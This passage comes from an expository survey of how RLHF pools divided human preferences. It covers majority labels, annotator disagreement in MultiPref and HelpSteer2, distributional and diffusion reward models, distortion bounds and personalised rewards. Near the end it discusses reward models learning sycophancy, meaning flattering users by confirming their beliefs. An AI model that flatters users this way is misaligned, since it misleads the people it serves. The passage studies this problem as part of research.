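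Whether C would be better depends on how much people like it. If everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, giving everyone A produces an average value of 0.55, so C is better if people value it at more than that. People would make the same choices whether they valued C at 0.9 or 0.1.

Using majority labels can change which response wins. If the data also include a response D, a slightly worse version of C that everyone ranks just below it, C beats D every time. This raises C's average to 67%, while A's stays at 55%, so a reward model trained on all the labels ranks C first. If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority label, A still wins, because 55% of people prefer it to every alternative. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects take this majority vote first. But keeping all the labels puts C, the compromise, first here only because someone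 happened to include D, and their survey treats such sensitivity to near-copies as a flaw.

Instead of using rewards, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a response, or random mixture of responses, that no other beats on average. It picks A with or without D, so it doesn't help the 45% either.

### Most comparisons have one label

Comparisons in RLHF usually have only one label, so their annotation entropy is zero however divided people are about them. *ResponseRank* (2025) started with a dataset that had four labels per comparison and randomly kept one of them "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

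For *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) needed public datasets with several labels per comparison. They used four, one of which has no human annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has since added another dataset with several labels per comparison, Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Labels per comparison | Annotators |
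|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | One for most; 7.6 on average for a subset of 3,217 | People |
| PRISM | One, because participants rated different responses | People |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | People |
| MultiPref | 4 | Two crowdworkers and two experts |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | People |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | Ten reward models |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that two other widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contain the judgements of the language model GPT-4. It also counts removing samples with large disagreements from HelpSteer2's preference data as a quality improvement. This makes sense for finding one good answer, but it removes the evidence needed to study divided preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing every annotator's labels so that others can examine why people disagreed.

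Even with four labels per pair, entropy can take only a few values, as with the moral tweets. The labels can show that division is common, but they are weak evidence about any one pair.

### What divides annotators, and what reward models make of it

The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets originally included only aggregated labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first posted in October 2024) released the individual annotators' labels. It counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

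They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
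| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators or collecting repeat labels. Two responses usually differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to length. Still, the list of causes suggests that much of the disagreement is about style.

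They next trained reward models from Llama-3-8B, a small language model. One version learned to predict helpfulness ratings using HelpSteer2's aggregated labels. Its average reward gap was 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed and nearly as large, at 1.34, for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

Their proposed alternative gives each response a normal distribution of rewards with its own mean and standard deviation, so the difference between two responses' rewards is also normally distributed. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training matches the probabilities of these categories to the annotators' labels.

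Modelling the difference in reward between two responses as a distribution separates cases that a Bradley–Terry model treats as identical. Suppose two responses have the same mean reward. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the distributional model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, half of them for each response.

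The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices and its detection score (AUROC). This score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair without such division, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the Bradley–Terry models, a small reward gap counts as a sign of division.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
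|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained as Zhang and colleagues propose | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

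Training on all the labels didn't help the Bradley–Terry models detect division, whereas soft labels clearly helped Kohli's models find contested items in ChaosNLI. One possible reason is that a small gap between two responses' scores can mean either that people are divided or that the responses are equally good. MultiPref also has only four labels per item, compared with 100 in ChaosNLI. All three distributional models detect division better than the Bradley–Terry models do. The older mean-and-variance model is much less accurate at predicting choices, but Zhang and colleagues' two models lose little or no accuracy. Even so, a detection score of 0.58 to 0.65 is weak, and a developer who used these models to remove divided pairs would also remove many others.

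The older mean-and-variance method learns only from which response people chose. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so choices alone can't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this problem with additional quality labels. The fixed boundaries for ties and strong preferences in Zhang and colleagues' method serve a similar purpose, which may partly explain its better results.

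### Rewards with more than one peak

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two camps with nobody between them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a model that refines random noise step by step into a reward, guided by the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times produces a set of rewards whose distribution can have several peaks.

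On HelpSteer2, the model's rewards had more than one peak for 38% of the responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Multiple peaks were therefore more common when raters disagreed, but still frequent when they roughly agreed. The human ratings are also an uncertain guide, because three to five ratings can easily form separate clusters by chance. For correctness, the model's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human ratings was 0.251, worse than the 0.224 from predicting the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For helpfulness, the model did slightly better than that baseline, at 0.215 against 0.231.

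The diffusion model averaged 66.2 on standard reward-model benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-number model with the same training data and underlying language model. But it usually outputs the average of its 32 rewards, so a response that divides people can get the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that methods designed for diversity can still end up selecting one target.

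Halpern and colleagues (2025) keep several reward models instead. They call a set of reward models "pairwise calibrated" if the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the three-response example, one model for each camp, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, matches the annotators' shares exactly. The method requires several labels per comparison but not the annotators' identities. However, many different sets of models can fit the same shares.

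On all four of their datasets, two to four reward models matched the annotators' shares better than any single model that always assigns one response a probability of 100%. This is a weak baseline, because predicting 50% for every pair also beats such a model whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it was in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). An ordinary Bradley–Terry model's probabilities would be a fairer comparison.

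A chatbot with a reward model for each camp must still choose which one to use. If it picks one at random according to the weights, a person gets their preferred response with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, whereas giving everyone A would satisfy 55%. Separate models help when the chatbot shows people both responses or knows which camp they belong to.

### Rewards for groups and for individuals

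Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction a pooled method can lose. They describe the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction possible divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. It depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the response they like more. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

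(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

When β is 5, a person picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and this limit is 2.53. Nash learning reaches the limit. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's, and it can be far worse when the chatbot has to stay close to the original model.

These results assume that everyone gets the same response, or the same random mixture of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops that assumption. If two equally large groups each value a different response at 1 and the other at 0, any shared policy averages 0.5, while a policy that gives each group its preferred response averages 1. The paper's method learns what to give each group from one comparison per person, even if the groups overlap. The paper compares each group's result with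 the best single policy for that group.

They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated choices for training. The best single policy for the worst-served group would have given that group 8% more satisfaction than their method did (a distortion of 1.08) and 28% more than Nash learning did (1.28). Rating coffees is much simpler than judging open-ended text, and the method's advantage depends on group membership helping to predict taste. Tests by Orlikowski and colleagues showed that demographic membership often helps little. Giving a group that makes up 10% of users the same guarantee as the whole population also takes about ten times as many comparisons in total.

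Personalised reward models are meant to learn each user's preferences, but the shortage of labels per person is again a serious obstacle. PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per user. In *EXACT* (2026), separate reward models for ten PRISM users predicted their choices with 50% to 59% accuracy, depending on the underlying language model, where guessing would give 50%. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only users with at least five comparisons and suitably personal, contested prompts, which left 723 from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. Community Alignment should help, because it has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM.

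On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best existing reward models chose the response that suited the user 75.9% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% when it also received the criteria that mattered to that user. Those criteria largely reveal the answer, so the result mainly shows that the test is solvable. It also suggests that asking users what they want may work better than inferring it from a few choices.

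### One shared standard or several

A developer who could identify every camp might still not want to serve each one differently. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response suggests some, and the other says physical discipline is never acceptable. A developer can reasonably insist on the second response, no matter how many users would prefer the first.

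Much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found is about length, format and technical level, which a chatbot can adapt without weakening a safety rule. But people also disagree about the rules themselves and about how a refusal should sound. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that a written "constitution" for a chatbot is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles. A shared standard therefore still needs a way to settle disagreement, though it settles the disagreement once and in a form that people can inspect.

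For sets of reward models, Halpern and colleagues propose guarding against extreme views by removing the models that disagree most with the population. They prove that this need not harm calibration much. However, disagreement with the population measures only how unusual a view is, so the method can remove a harmless minority view as easily as a dangerous one.

Consistency is another reason for a single standard. A chatbot might, for example, always ask for clarification when a prompt has two readings, or refuse whenever any annotator considers an answer unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic evaluation penalises such policies. A language model acting as judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as when annotators agreed (73%). Among the 50 prompts that looked most divisive in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying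 and refusing, and the judge favoured complying every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on items where people agree. Defenders of personalisation can reply that a consistent rule, such as using the level of detail each user prefers, doesn't require identical responses.

The most serious worry about personal rewards is flattery, because a model that learns from one person's approval may learn to confirm whatever that person believes. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small partly to avoid such echo chambers. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a range of tailored answers on highly contested questions, but warn that an apparently neutral answer can contain a biased framing. Pooling doesn't prevent flattery. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that the scores of an ordinary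 Bradley–Terry model were correlated with sycophancy. This weakens the case for pooling but doesn't show that personal rewards are safe, since they contain more information about what each user likes to hear.

The case for representing camps is strongest when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whose users come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 0.05 for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 0.9 for each of the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises average satisfaction by 0.14, yet four-fifths of the labels favour leaving it out.

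Training on data that represent the chatbot's users, as Kraus and Kroll recommend, wouldn't solve this problem, because the annotators are already its users. Using a separate reward for each income group could solve it if students were willing to disclose their income. A shared rule that every answer about paying for college mentions financial aid could also solve it, and would inform students who don't know they qualify.
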